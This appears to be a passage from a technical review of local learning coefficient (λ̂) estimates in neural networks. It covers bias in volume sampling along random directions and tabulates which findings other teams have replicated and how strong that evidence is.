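The complaint about the amount of computation is fair for ResNet18, where each chain processed the equivalent of 123 passes through the training set and still didn't settle in shallow directions. But measuring volume along random directions has its own bias. In a region with 1,000 dimensions, half with a radius of 1 and half with a radius of 10, nearly every random direction reaches the boundary at a distance of about 1.4, because the narrow dimensions limit it. A ball with the same volume has a radius of about 3.2, so a typical sample underestimates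 the volume by about 350 orders of magnitude. The average over all directions is correct, but it depends on rare directions that a practical sample will almost never include.

Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by choosing flatter directions more often, based on the gradient statistics that the Adam optimizer stores. Overestimates are very unlikely, so they treat larger estimates as more accurate. They say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the truth, and suggest checking them with a series of SGLD runs at different temperatures, which would be more accurate but slower.

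This bias may also explain why their volumes scaled with an exponent of n/2, like those of a regular model. Almost every random direction has a component along which the loss is quadratic, so the distance r grows as the square root of the tolerance. The volume is computed from r to the power n, so its exponent is n/2 even if most dimensions are flat, unless the prior cuts off the flat dimensions first. The scaling is therefore weak evidence that the networks lack degeneracy.

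### Which results have other researchers repeated?

In the table, similar results from other teams count as partial replications even if the networks differ.

| Finding | Other teams | Training runs | Sampler settings | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ̂ matches the exact LLC in linear networks | Second benchmark with exact local values | 54 to 100 networks per size | Five samplers, many step sizes | Value and order |
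| λ̂ jumps when a toy model of superposition rearranges | One post reports reproducing it | 8 runs with transitions, then 400 more | Step size tuned separately for static arrangements | Order, and rough values for three arrangements |
| λ̂ falls as networks grok modular addition | Similar curves from two other teams | 100 | Large changes in value on one trained network | Direction |
| λ̂ divides transformer training into stages | Rises and falls in list-sorting models | 5 per model | Fixed within each model | Timing of some changes |
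| Induction heads have distinct rLLC curves | Related measure in Pythia-1B | 4 | Fixed | Grouping of heads |
| λ̂ rises with the number of memorized tasks | None found | 24 networks, mainly one seed | Fixed | Direction, up to 32 tasks |
| Pythia models get harder to compress as λ̂ rises | None found | One per model size | Different for each size | Direction within a model |
| Higher learning rates lower λ̂ in ResNet18 | Little relation on MNIST | 5 per learning rate | Calibrated once | Direction in this network |
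| λ̂ rises when an agent changes strategy | None found | 25 | Fixed | Direction |

Only the linear networks provide good evidence that the estimated values are accurate. For the other findings, more training runs make it less likely that the pattern is due to chance, but they don't remove an error that the sampler makes in every run. The hundred grokking runs, for example, show that the fall in λ̂ is repeatable at one group of settings, but not that a longer chain or a lower temperature would give the same curve.

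The teams are also less independent than they appear in the table. Most of the main studies have Lau, Hoogland, Wang or Murfet as an author, and many of the others use the same estimator with similar settings. The list-sorting models and the grokking runs are therefore valuable outside checks on the patterns, though not on the estimator.

No published exact replication of these experiments appears to have failed. The closest case is the MNIST study that found little relation between λ̂ and the learning rate, but it used a different network and much shorter chains. Some later runs of the two-layer language model also lacked the stage in which λ̂ falls. Few researchers have tried exact replications, so the lack of reported failures is only weak evidence that the results are robust.
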